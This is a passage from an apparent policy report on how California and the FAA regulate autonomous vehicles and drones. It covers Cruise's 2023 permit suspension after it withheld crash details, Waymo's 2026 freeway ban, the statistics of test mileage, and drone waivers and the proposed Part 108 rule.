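- **Immediate danger (testing permit).** Section 227.42(c) required the DMV to suspend a testing permit at once if the safety of people on the road demanded it. The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit, but the California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars might respond in the same way.
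- **Dangerous omission (testing permit).** Section 227.42(b)(5) covered any act or omission that made a company's testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The DMV again cited what Cruise had left out, which had kept it from judging the cars' safety in time.

Neither ground about Cruise's silence mentioned intent, so the DMV didn't have to prove that anyone had meant to deceive it.

The suspension had no fixed length. The California DMV said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it would reinstate the permits only when Cruise had met its requirements. Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested a fix, and say why it hadn't shared complete data at first. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, which in effect returned it to the first stage. The CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day.

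### Why Cruise left out the dragging

Cruise insisted it had shown the DMV the full clip several times on 3 October, but the highway patrol publicly backed the DMV. The day after the suspension, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Wood had probably played the full clip for the DMV, or tried to, from a computer with a poor internet connection. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remembered it that way, though one supported the DMV's account, and a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. On 13 October, when Cruise showed the DMV its new compilation, an official reportedly asked where the nine-camera version they had seen was, which suggests the DMV had seen at least part of the full clip. Some officials may also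 have looked away in shock.

Nobody at the meeting told the DMV that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's plan for every briefing was to play the video and wait for questions. The investigators blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They also found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. For hours after senior staff knew about the dragging, the company continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

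Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full clip the same afternoon and answered the city's questions about it, which a company planning to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But some staff knew how much the dragging mattered. Before the NHTSA call, a deputy general counsel described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". After the DMV meeting, one of the Cruise attendees said "we dodged a bullet", according to an employee who heard it second-hand.

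The investigators worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators, so their finding on intent deserves some caution. Still, the evidence better fits a company that hoped nobody would ask than one that planned a cover-up, though the result for the DMV was much the same.

The account Cruise gave the CPUC is also in dispute. In a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), one of its analysts said that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he never offered her a video. He says he offered one and she declined. Messages that Cruise staff exchanged before the dispute began support his account of the video offer, but he did not tell her about the dragging.

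Cruise's written reports to NHTSA on 3 and 10 October also left out the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise had assigned the reports to a paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. In the second, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It added the dragging to its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to. On the morning of 3 October, a Cruise executive also emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that left out the dragging. Cruise didn't file the state's crash report form for autonomous vehicles, because it concluded that the form applied only to cars on testing permits. Under that interpretation, a company had fewer reporting duties once it reached the stage with the most cars and passengers.

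### Penalties, the recall and GM's exit

Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless service in the rest of the country too, including Phoenix, Houston, Austin and Miami.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 vehicles to correct the software |
| 14 December 2023 | Cruise announces that it will cut 24% of its staff |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC approves a settlement of $112,500 |
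| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA announces a consent order with a $1.5 million penalty |
| 14 November 2024 | Federal prosecutors announce a criminal fine of $500,000 |
| 10 December 2024 | GM announces that it will stop funding Cruise's robotaxis |

In its recall report, Cruise said the new software would have kept the car still after the 2 October collision.

Cruise first offered to pay the CPUC $75,000, and a judge there asked why it shouldn't pay $112,500, the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days in which it had withheld the full facts. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise accepted the higher figure and agreed to send the CPUC more collision reports. NHTSA issued its order over Cruise's incomplete crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* adds that Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations and meet NHTSA officials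 every quarter. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors deferred the charge under an agreement with the company.

The three payments come to about $2.1 million. GM lost $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cruise sidelines entire U.S. robotaxi fleet to focus on rebuilding ‘public trust’*. That is about $7 million a day, so the payments equalled roughly seven hours of losses. Cruise's loss of its California driverless permits, which it never got back, mattered far more.

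GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition in robotaxis. The suspension added to both problems, since Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo kept growing. But the crash alone can't explain GM's decision, because Cruise was already losing a lot of money before it, and Ford had closed its own robotaxi unit, Argo, in 2022.

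### Did the conditions work?

A defender of staged permits can point to how quickly the DMV acted. It cut Cruise's fleet eight days after the CPUC vote and stopped its driverless cars 22 days after the crash. The CPUC settlement took more than eight months, and the federal penalties took about a year. The DMV didn't have to wait for a court or for Exponent's analysis, which arrived in December. It also left Waymo's service alone, so San Francisco still had robotaxis while Cruise dealt with its problems.

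A critic would answer that Cruise should not have grown so fast. Its night fleet had gone from 30 cars to 300 in about 14 months, and neither agency had required it to grow in stages. The CPUC left technical safety to the DMV, whose permit had no fleet limit until problems began. San Francisco had asked for staged growth before the CPUC vote.

Smaller stages might have reduced the traffic blockages, but they probably wouldn't have exposed the fault behind the dragging. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles at each main step. If such an event happens about once in five million miles, a rough rate based on one crash, a test of that length has about a 1 in 100 chance of producing one. A regulator that required full approval before use would also have trouble detecting such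 a rare fault, so it matters how quickly the regulator hears about the first case.

The permit system's greatest weakness was that the DMV didn't know what Cruise's engineers knew, so it couldn't decide for itself whether to ground the fleet. On 3 October, the engineers asked whether to ground it until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise's driverless cars continued to operate with the same software for three more weeks.

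The DMV depended on Cruise's account because Cruise had the recordings, although others had pieces of the evidence. At the scene, the police let Cruise take the car in return for a copy of a 14-second clip that didn't show the dragging. A contractor for Cruise photographed a trail of blood. Bystanders posted video, and one of Cruise's engineers noted that viewers could work out from it that the car had moved. By the evening of 3 October, NHTSA and three city agencies had the full clip or had watched it. On 6 October, *Forbes* reported a city politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. The DMV asked for more footage four days later.

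Having several agencies involved therefore made it harder for Cruise to hide the dragging, but the facts came out slowly because the agencies had no routine for sharing evidence. The 2026 rules require companies to send the DMV the crash reports they file with NHTSA, but that would not have solved the problem, because Cruise's first two reports left out the dragging. Requiring companies to give the DMV the raw recordings within a day of any serious injury would have helped much more, because the DMV would not have had to rely on the company's description of the crash.

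### The four questions

1. **How fast did the regime act on new evidence?** It took 22 days to stop the cars after the crash. Eleven of them passed before the DMV had the full clip, and another 11 before it issued the orders. Better access to evidence would have shortened only the first half.

2. **How finely could it adjust?** The DMV cut the fleet by half, then took away the driverless permits but not the permit to test with a safety driver. The fleet cut needed Cruise's agreement, however, and a company that refused would have left the DMV to choose between suspension and nothing. The power to impose restrictions, which it gained in 2026, closes that gap.

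3. **Who held the evidence?** Cruise did, and the DMV found out what was missing only because it talked to NHTSA. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) later changed what companies must report to that agency.

4. **Did it loosen as well as tighten?** California loosened Cruise's conditions readily in the 14 months before the crash, on evidence that the CPUC itself considered incomplete. After the suspension, the DMV told Cruise what it had to show to get the permits back but set no deadline for its own decision. GM closed the business before the DMV had restored them, so the case offers little evidence of how well the regime loosens conditions after a company has fixed a fault.

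## Waymo on California's freeways, 2025-2026

Waymo kept its driverless permits when Cruise lost its own in 2023. By late 2025 it was giving more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and over ten days that November, both its service and its permit area grew.

On 12 November 2025 Waymo announced that it would offer rides on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It offered them first to a select group of riders, according to KGO-TV's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025), and extended its Bay Area service to San Jose and the city's airport. The cars had already driven on California's freeways for years without public passengers, a spokesperson told Paoletto (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

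On 21 November the DMV approved a larger permit area for Waymo, whose cars had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly to the city of Los Angeles in the south. The new area covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento, and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In the same report, Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said that driverless cars should meet a higher standard before their use becomes widespread.

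The DMV's approval set the outer limit of where Waymo could operate, and Waymo chose how quickly to expand within it. Waymo also needed the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and for a new vehicle, the Ojai. The CPUC moved more slowly, with its staff ruling on 14 August 2026, almost nine months after the DMV's approval (CPUC, 2026).

### Construction zones, April to July 2026

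Freeway construction crews close lanes and ramps for a few hours at a time and mark the closures with signs and cones. A driving system therefore has to detect when a lane it used yesterday is closed for construction.

Waymo's cars first drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April. Waymo reported the incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers use to notify the federal regulator of a defect. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until staff had put better closure procedures in place.

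On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones and into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given too much weight to avoiding another hazard and so treated the closed lane as safer, or both. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time pausing it for rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami.

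The recall took longer. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, and the company filed it on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles. The version NHTSA received that day did not describe a finished remedy, but Waymo had started installing new software on 16 June, and every affected car had it by 29 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and slowed a car down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

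Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It resumed freeway trips for riders in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

Waymo seems to have made all of these decisions itself. It told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily. A DMV spokesperson later mentioned "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents but didn't say who had imposed them (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The DMV had adopted section 228.22, which lets it restrict a permit, only three weeks before those incidents.

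A voluntary pause is fast, and Waymo's took a day to put in place. But the company also decides when to lift it. A formal restriction would have required Waymo to show the DMV that its fix worked before the cars returned to freeways.

### The freeway ban of 11 November

Despite the fix, Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

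Two incidents in that period prompted the DMV to act. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars running a traffic break, in which officers drive across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Video of the encounter spread widely. Three more Waymo cars were involved in incidents with closed lanes on 9 November.

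Two days later the DMV barred the company from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways" by changing both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's statement that Waymo's freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, a finding that let the DMV act without notice.

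The public heard about the order on 17 November, when the DMV announced it by email, six days after it took effect. The DMV must give 30 days' public notice before it approves a driverless service, and riders could reasonably expect to hear promptly when the department finds part of that service dangerous.

The ban has no end date and lasts until Waymo shows that it "has taken effective corrective actions" to address the problems behind the order. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will then review the fixes, and it can keep the ban if problems remain or new information points to a continuing hazard. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways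 After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timetable.

Waymo didn't dispute the order in its public statements. It said the encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway operations. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, and it planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. In effect, the DMV had returned Waymo to the first permit stage on freeways and left it at the last stage everywhere else.

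The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway service in every other market. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the affected areas as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cruise had also stopped nationwide after California suspended its permits. A company's cars run the same software in each state, so it can't easily argue that a fault found in Burlingame is harmless in Phoenix.

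On 19 November Waymo filed two more federal recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November. As of 30 November it still had no fix for the closed-lane problem, and the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

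### A good average with a bad spot

The DMV imposed the ban on a company with very good overall safety figures. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). The company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

Waymo's researchers explained the method in an earlier, smaller study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA that happened while its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For the human benchmark, they used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, included only passenger vehicles on similar streets, and gave more weight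 to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure because people often don't report minor injuries to the police.

The sample is now large enough that luck can't explain the result. Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are roughly 3 to 4 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the city and the adjustments. At 3 per million, human drivers would have had about 800 injury crashes in 270 million miles. With an 82% reduction, Waymo would have had about 150.

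The human benchmark is easier to question. Waymo raises it because it assumes that about a third of human injury crashes never reach police records. Without that adjustment, an 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%, which is still large. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it describes the average driver rather than a sober, careful one in a new vehicle.

Insurance claims offer a partial check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against drivers of recent car models, and found about 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The lead author worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, but some co-authors worked for Waymo, so the study isn't fully independent either.

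A more basic criticism is of relying on averages. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still be unacceptable, for example if it moves risk onto vulnerable people, drives in ways that a court would call negligent in a human, or repeats a dangerous behaviour that ought to lead to a recall. The freeway incidents fit all three descriptions fairly well. Construction workers on foot bear the risk, a human who drove between the cones would probably get a ticket, and Waymo has now filed two recalls for the behaviour.

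A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide such a fault. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and has 54 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 300, a reduction of 82%. Suppose also that one mile in every 10,000 runs through a construction closure, and that the cars have injury crashes there at a hundred times the human rate. Those 10,000 miles would add about three crashes, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Someone reading only the total would not notice the danger to road crews.

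Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the autumn involved no collisions, so a count of injury crashes would have recorded them as safe driving. The 2025 study also compared surface streets only, so it doesn't measure how Waymo's cars perform on freeways. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than in cities, which leaves less room for improvement there.

Waymo has had similar trouble with other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but didn't stop.

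Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass school buses, and sometimes kill people when they do. If Waymo's cars are safer overall, a ban that sends riders back to human drivers might cause more injuries than it prevents. That would be a strong argument against suspending the whole service, but it is weaker against the freeway ban, because Waymo's published comparison doesn't cover freeways, the first fix had failed, and street service continued.

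### What test miles can prove

It's natural to read California's required test miles as proof of safety, but a short calculation shows how little they can prove.

Suppose crashes of some kind happen at a constant rate of r per mile, independently of each other. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

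e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if a car drives n miles with no crashes, its true crash rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 50,000 miles with no injury crashes, the bound is 3/50,000, or 60 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers have about 3 per million, so a test of that length with no injury crashes rules out only cars that are more than 20 times as dangerous as a human driver.

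The table applies the same rule to several distances, with a human rate of 3 injury crashes per million miles. The last column gives the chance that a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would finish the test without an injury crash.

| Clean miles | What the distance corresponds to | Highest plausible rate, per million miles | Chance that a car ten times as dangerous passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
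| 25,000 | Expanding a light-vehicle permit | 120 | 47% |
| 50,000 | One test stage for light vehicles | 60 | 22% |
| 100,000 | Both test stages for a driverless car | 30 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | No California requirement for light vehicles | 3 | Almost nil |

A company would need to drive about a million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its car causes no more injury crashes than a human driver. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage, which would give an upper bound of 6 injury crashes per million miles if none occurred. The rules don't require the test miles to be free of injury crashes. One injury crash in 50,000 miles would raise the bound to about 95 per million, and the DMV would have to judge whether the crash mattered.

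Deaths are so rare that measuring a fleet's death rate takes a very long distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, contains the best-known version of this calculation. American drivers had caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles.

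In 2016 those numbers seemed to make proof unattainable. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but that total doesn't meet Kalra and Paddock's test because it spans many versions of the software and the record isn't free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but a simple count of fatal crashes would include this one.

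Waymo also accumulated most of those miles after it had permission to carry the public, which companies still in testing don't have. The California State Assembly counted just over 9 million test miles by all the state's permit holders in the year to 30 November 2025. At that pace, they would need about 30 years to reach 275 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't establish safety before release by test driving alone, and they recommended other methods of testing along with regulations that could change as the technology did. California's staged permits are close to the kind of regulation they recommended.

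The freeway incidents also show a weakness in the calculation. The rule of three treats crashes as independent, but cars running the same software will often make the same mistake at the same cones. Seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on 18 May, and three entered one closure on 5 November. Fifty cars passing one closure safely therefore provide much less evidence than one car passing fifty different closures.

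For a specific hazard, counting encounters makes more sense than counting miles. If Waymo's cars handled 300 varied freeway closures without a mistake, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 1%. After 3,000 closures without a mistake, it would be below about 0.1%. Waymo can collect this evidence in freeway tests with a specialist in the car, and can add unusual layouts on closed courses and in simulation. To lift the ban, the DMV requires evidence about construction zones and emergency vehicles, which suits the problem better than another 25,000 miles would.

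Mileage thresholds still have some use. They catch grossly unsafe cars, and they produce months of reports on system failures and stuck cars before the public rides in the cars. They also stop a company from going straight from a test track to paying passengers. But a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could finish a 50,000-mile stage in five days, so the threshold can't do much to slow a large company. Each software update also makes earlier miles weaker evidence about the current car. A threshold works as an entry requirement, but the most important evidence about rare hazards comes later, when the fleet is large enough to encounter them.

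### The four questions

1. **How fast did the regime act on new evidence?** The DMV banned freeway driving six days after the incident on US 101 and five days after the traffic break, well before Waymo had found a fix. Measured from the May incidents, it took almost six months, and in the meantime the DMV relied on Waymo's own pause and Waymo's own judgement that the summer update had worked.

2. **How finely could it adjust?** Much more finely than with Cruise in 2023. The DMV closed one type of road and left the streets open, and it still let Waymo test on freeways with a person in the car. The federal recall system is blunter in this respect, since a recall covers vehicles and not places. The open recall also gave the DMV grounds to suspend the entire fleet, but the freeway restriction made that unnecessary.

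3. **Who held the evidence?** Waymo did, for the most part. Its recall filings are the source for the Phoenix incidents and for the full count in the autumn. A deployed company must report crashes and immobilisations to the DMV, but a car that drives through a closed lane and out again causes neither. The highway patrol saw the I-280 incident because its officers were in it, and a bystander's video made it public. Requiring companies to report every entry into a closed lane would fill this gap cheaply, since Waymo already counts them.

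4. **Did it loosen as well as tighten?** The DMV widened Waymo's area greatly in November 2025, and freeway service came back in the summer of 2026 on the company's own decision. The ban has clear terms for its removal but no deadline for the DMV to decide. At the end of November Waymo was still working on the fix it would have to show.

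## Drone waivers and the rule meant to replace them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft and airspace, has a general rule for small drones and can grant individual operators waivers from it. It has approved thousands of waivers since 2016, and in August 2025 it proposed a second general rule that would make many of them unnecessary. The FAA is trying to turn the conditions it has set for individual operators into rules for everyone, while California still deals with driverless cars one company at a time.

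### Part 107 and its waivers

The FAA issued Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations in June 2016 to cover drones that weigh less than 55 pounds. It works much like a general permit. Anyone who passes a test on aviation rules can fly a drone for business, usually without asking the FAA to approve each flight, as long as the drone stays within set limits. The drone must normally stay below 400 feet and give way to all other aircraft, and each pilot can fly only one drone at a time. The pilot or a visual observer, a helper who watches the drone and the sky around it, must be able to see the drone throughout the flight.

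The rule that a drone must stay in sight costs businesses the most. A drone that stays in view can photograph a roof, but it can't inspect fifty miles of power line unless the company stations people along the route. The industry calls flight out of sight "beyond visual line of sight", or BVLOS.

eCFR's *List of regulations subject to waiver*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, names ten provisions that the FAA can waive. They include the rules on line of sight, visual observers, flying several drones at once, height and visibility, and flight over people. The FAA can't waive the need for a licensed pilot. It also can't waive the line-of-sight rule for a company that carries other people's goods for pay, so delivery firms need a different kind of approval.

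An applicant has to describe the whole operation and show that it would be safe under the waiver's terms. Applicants send the FAA a plan of the operation and an analysis of its hazards, including how they will address each one. The FAA can impose any further limits it considers necessary, according to CustomsMobile's *Waiver policy and requirements*, which reproduces the regulation.

Waivers vary widely in length. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for one individual lasted two days, 6 and 7 June, while companies often get about three years. The FAA can cancel any waiver at any time by giving notice, and generally does so when the operator no longer needs the waiver or has abused it, or when an unforeseen safety problem appears. California's DMV, by contrast, must ordinarily give notice and a chance for a hearing before it acts against a deployment permit.

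### One waiver, condition by condition

Flying Lion, a company in Redondo Beach, California, holds a waiver to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) from 23 June 2026 to 31 July 2029. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) contains 33 special conditions, most of which deal with the risk of an unseen drone hitting a helicopter or a small plane.

**Observers.** Flying Lion can fly without observers if it keeps its drones low or close to structures. With observers, it can fly anywhere in its approved area up to 400 feet, but it needs enough of them to watch the sky for two miles in every direction around the drone. A small plane flying at 120 miles per hour covers two miles in a minute, so the drone pilot would have about a minute to move out of the way. The observers need a hands-free, two-way link to the pilot and a backup, and if the link fails, the flight must end as soon as it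 safely can.

**Height.** Without observers, a drone must stay within 200 feet of the ground, or within 200 feet of the top of any object no more than 100 feet away from it. Next to a 150-foot building, it could climb to 350 feet. The FAA calls this "shielding", because crewed aircraft seldom fly so close to buildings, trees and towers. The ceiling is 400 feet, and it is lower near some airports. Other kinds of site have separate limits. Above a buried pipeline, for instance, the drone can fly up to 250 feet but must stay within 100 feet of the pipeline or its right of way.

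The company chooses its sites using the procedures in its application. It surveys each site for obstacles, checks that the radio signal reaches the whole route, and sets a geofence, a software boundary that the drone won't cross. It must also notify every airport and heliport within three miles. If the drone loses its radio link, it follows a preprogrammed route.

**Detecting other aircraft.** Flying Lion must monitor an ADS-B receiver during every flight and can't use a phone or an internet service instead. Aircraft with ADS-B broadcast their position, height and speed about once a second, and the receiver shows the pilot any that are nearby. The drone must not broadcast ADS-B, because large numbers of drones could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

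The same waiver lets one pilot fly up to four drones at once if the drones follow planned routes on autopilot. It also lowers the minimum visibility from the usual three miles to half a mile. Flying Lion can use only the make and model of drone named in its application, and a different one requires an amendment or a new waiver.

Many of the conditions require the company to keep lists of its pilots and drones, training records and an up-to-date operations manual, and to show them to the FAA on request. How well these conditions work depends on how often the FAA asks to see the records.

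### Applications and refusals

In 2018 the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, published an audit called *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes*. The auditors found that few drone operators had ever been inspected for compliance with their waivers. They also found that the FAA had refused 73% of requests to waive operating limits such as line of sight, and that it had a large backlog of requests to fly in airspace used by crewed aircraft.

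The refusals continued. In *Drones* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the outcomes of every Part 107 waiver request from fiscal years 2019 through 2021.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 3,492 | 20% |
| Partly approved | 97 | 1% |
| Refused | 10,712 | 63% |
| Withdrawn or cancelled | 2,797 | 16% |
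| Total | 17,098 | 100% |

FAA officials told GAO that most refusals went to applicants who had sent incomplete information. But nine of the 15 industry groups and companies that GAO interviewed said the FAA hadn't made clear what would satisfy it. One described a process of trial and error, in which the applicant proposes a safety measure and then finds out whether the FAA will accept it.

Ten of the 15 said different FAA offices had given them conflicting answers. One company had a waiver to fly a large drone out of sight, until the FAA told the company it could no longer use that drone. Officials asked the company to reapply by another route, then called a day later to tell it not to, because another office would refuse. The drone had been grounded for months when GAO spoke to the company.

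The FAA has long aimed to decide waiver requests within 90 days. Eight of the 15 told GAO that reviews took a long time because several offices had to agree. The 2018 audit had already warned that delays could lead operators to fly without permission.

### How waivers became standard terms

Some waivers became so routine that the FAA wrote them into the general rule. Operators used to need a waiver to fly at night or over people, but in January 2021 the FAA changed Part 107 to allow both under fixed conditions. Night pilots need extra training, and their drones need a flashing light visible from three miles away. For flights over people, the rule divides drones into four categories, based largely on how badly each could hurt someone it hit.

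The FAA told GAO that it had based the rule's provisions on flights over people on lessons from earlier waivers. However, officials couldn't produce any record of which lessons they had used, or how. Thousands of approved flights had probably reassured them, but nobody outside the FAA can check the evidence.

BVLOS waivers have similarly converged without a change in the rule. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Unmanned Vehicle Technologies, an Arkansas company, has many of the same conditions as Flying Lion's, often word for word. These include the geofence, the site survey, the two-mile radius for observers and the ADS-B receiver.

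The main difference is the shielding limit, which was 100 feet for the Arkansas company in May 2025 and 200 feet for Flying Lion in June 2026. Two waivers for different companies can't prove that the FAA has loosened its general practice, but other evidence suggests that 200 feet has become common. The drone maker Skydio lists the same height in training slides for another waiver. Skydio's *Part 91 Certificate of Waiver* also lists it for the Presidio Trust, the federal agency that runs a large park in San Francisco. The Trust can fly without observers at up to 200 feet, or higher within 50 feet of a structure, if it uses ADS-B.

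Public agencies such as police and fire departments have a separate route to BVLOS flight under Part 91, the general rules for aircraft, by asking the FAA to waive the rule on seeing and avoiding other aircraft. *Drone Normalization* (2026), the FAA's four-year strategy, reports that the agency has sped up approvals for emergency services.

The strategy also reports that staff now use AI to process Part 107 waivers faster. President Trump ordered this in June 2025. According to Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, companies increasingly use AI to write their applications too.

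The FAA had approved 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, according to an inspector general's count reported in McNabb's *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (2025). GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) puts the number above 1,000 by December 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the FAA approved more than four times as many in those 14 months as in the previous eight years.

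FAA officials told GAO in 2023 that the law limited how far they could standardise waivers, because a waiver is by nature an exception. In practice, an operator that accepts the usual terms now gets something close to a general permit, although it still has to apply.

### Exemptions for delivery companies

A company that wants to deliver other people's parcels beyond the pilot's sight needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135. The FAA wrote that rule for small airlines, and some of its requirements, such as carrying flight manuals on board, make no sense for drones. A drone company therefore asks for exemptions from those requirements, then goes through the same five-phase certification as an airline.

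By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests and certified four companies: Wing (owned by Google's parent company) and UPS Flight Forward in 2019, Amazon in 2020 and Zipline in 2022. It has since certified three more. McNabb reports that the average processing time fell from two and a half years to between six and eight months. Such a large drop suggests that FAA staff learned from the early cases, though the applicants may also have improved.

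Farmers' spraying drones are often too heavy for Part 107, and the FAA approved many of them through exemptions under another law. The exemptions covered 38 models by April 2024, and the FAA counted more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators by 2025.

In July 2024 the FAA let several companies fly delivery drones beyond their operators' sight in the same airspace near Dallas. The companies use traffic-management services, which share planned routes so that the drones don't collide. Once the FAA has accepted one of these services, it can use what it has learned to more quickly review other operators who use the same service, without waiting for a new regulation.

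### The proposed Part 108

The FAA published its proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet. An operator would need FAA approval for the area where it planned to fly, but it wouldn't have to justify each exception to Part 107. The drone's manufacturer would declare that the model meets accepted industry standards, a lighter process than the type certification an airliner needs.

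The proposal has two levels of approval. An operating permit would cover lower-risk flights, with a light review and limits on fleet size and drone weight. A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones of no more than 55 pounds each, and a surveying company could have up to 25 of no more than 110 pounds each. An operating certificate would cover larger fleets, heavier drones and flights over more crowded areas. To get one, a company would need a formal training programme and a safety management system, which is a standing process for finding and fixing hazards. The FAA would also supervise the company more closely.

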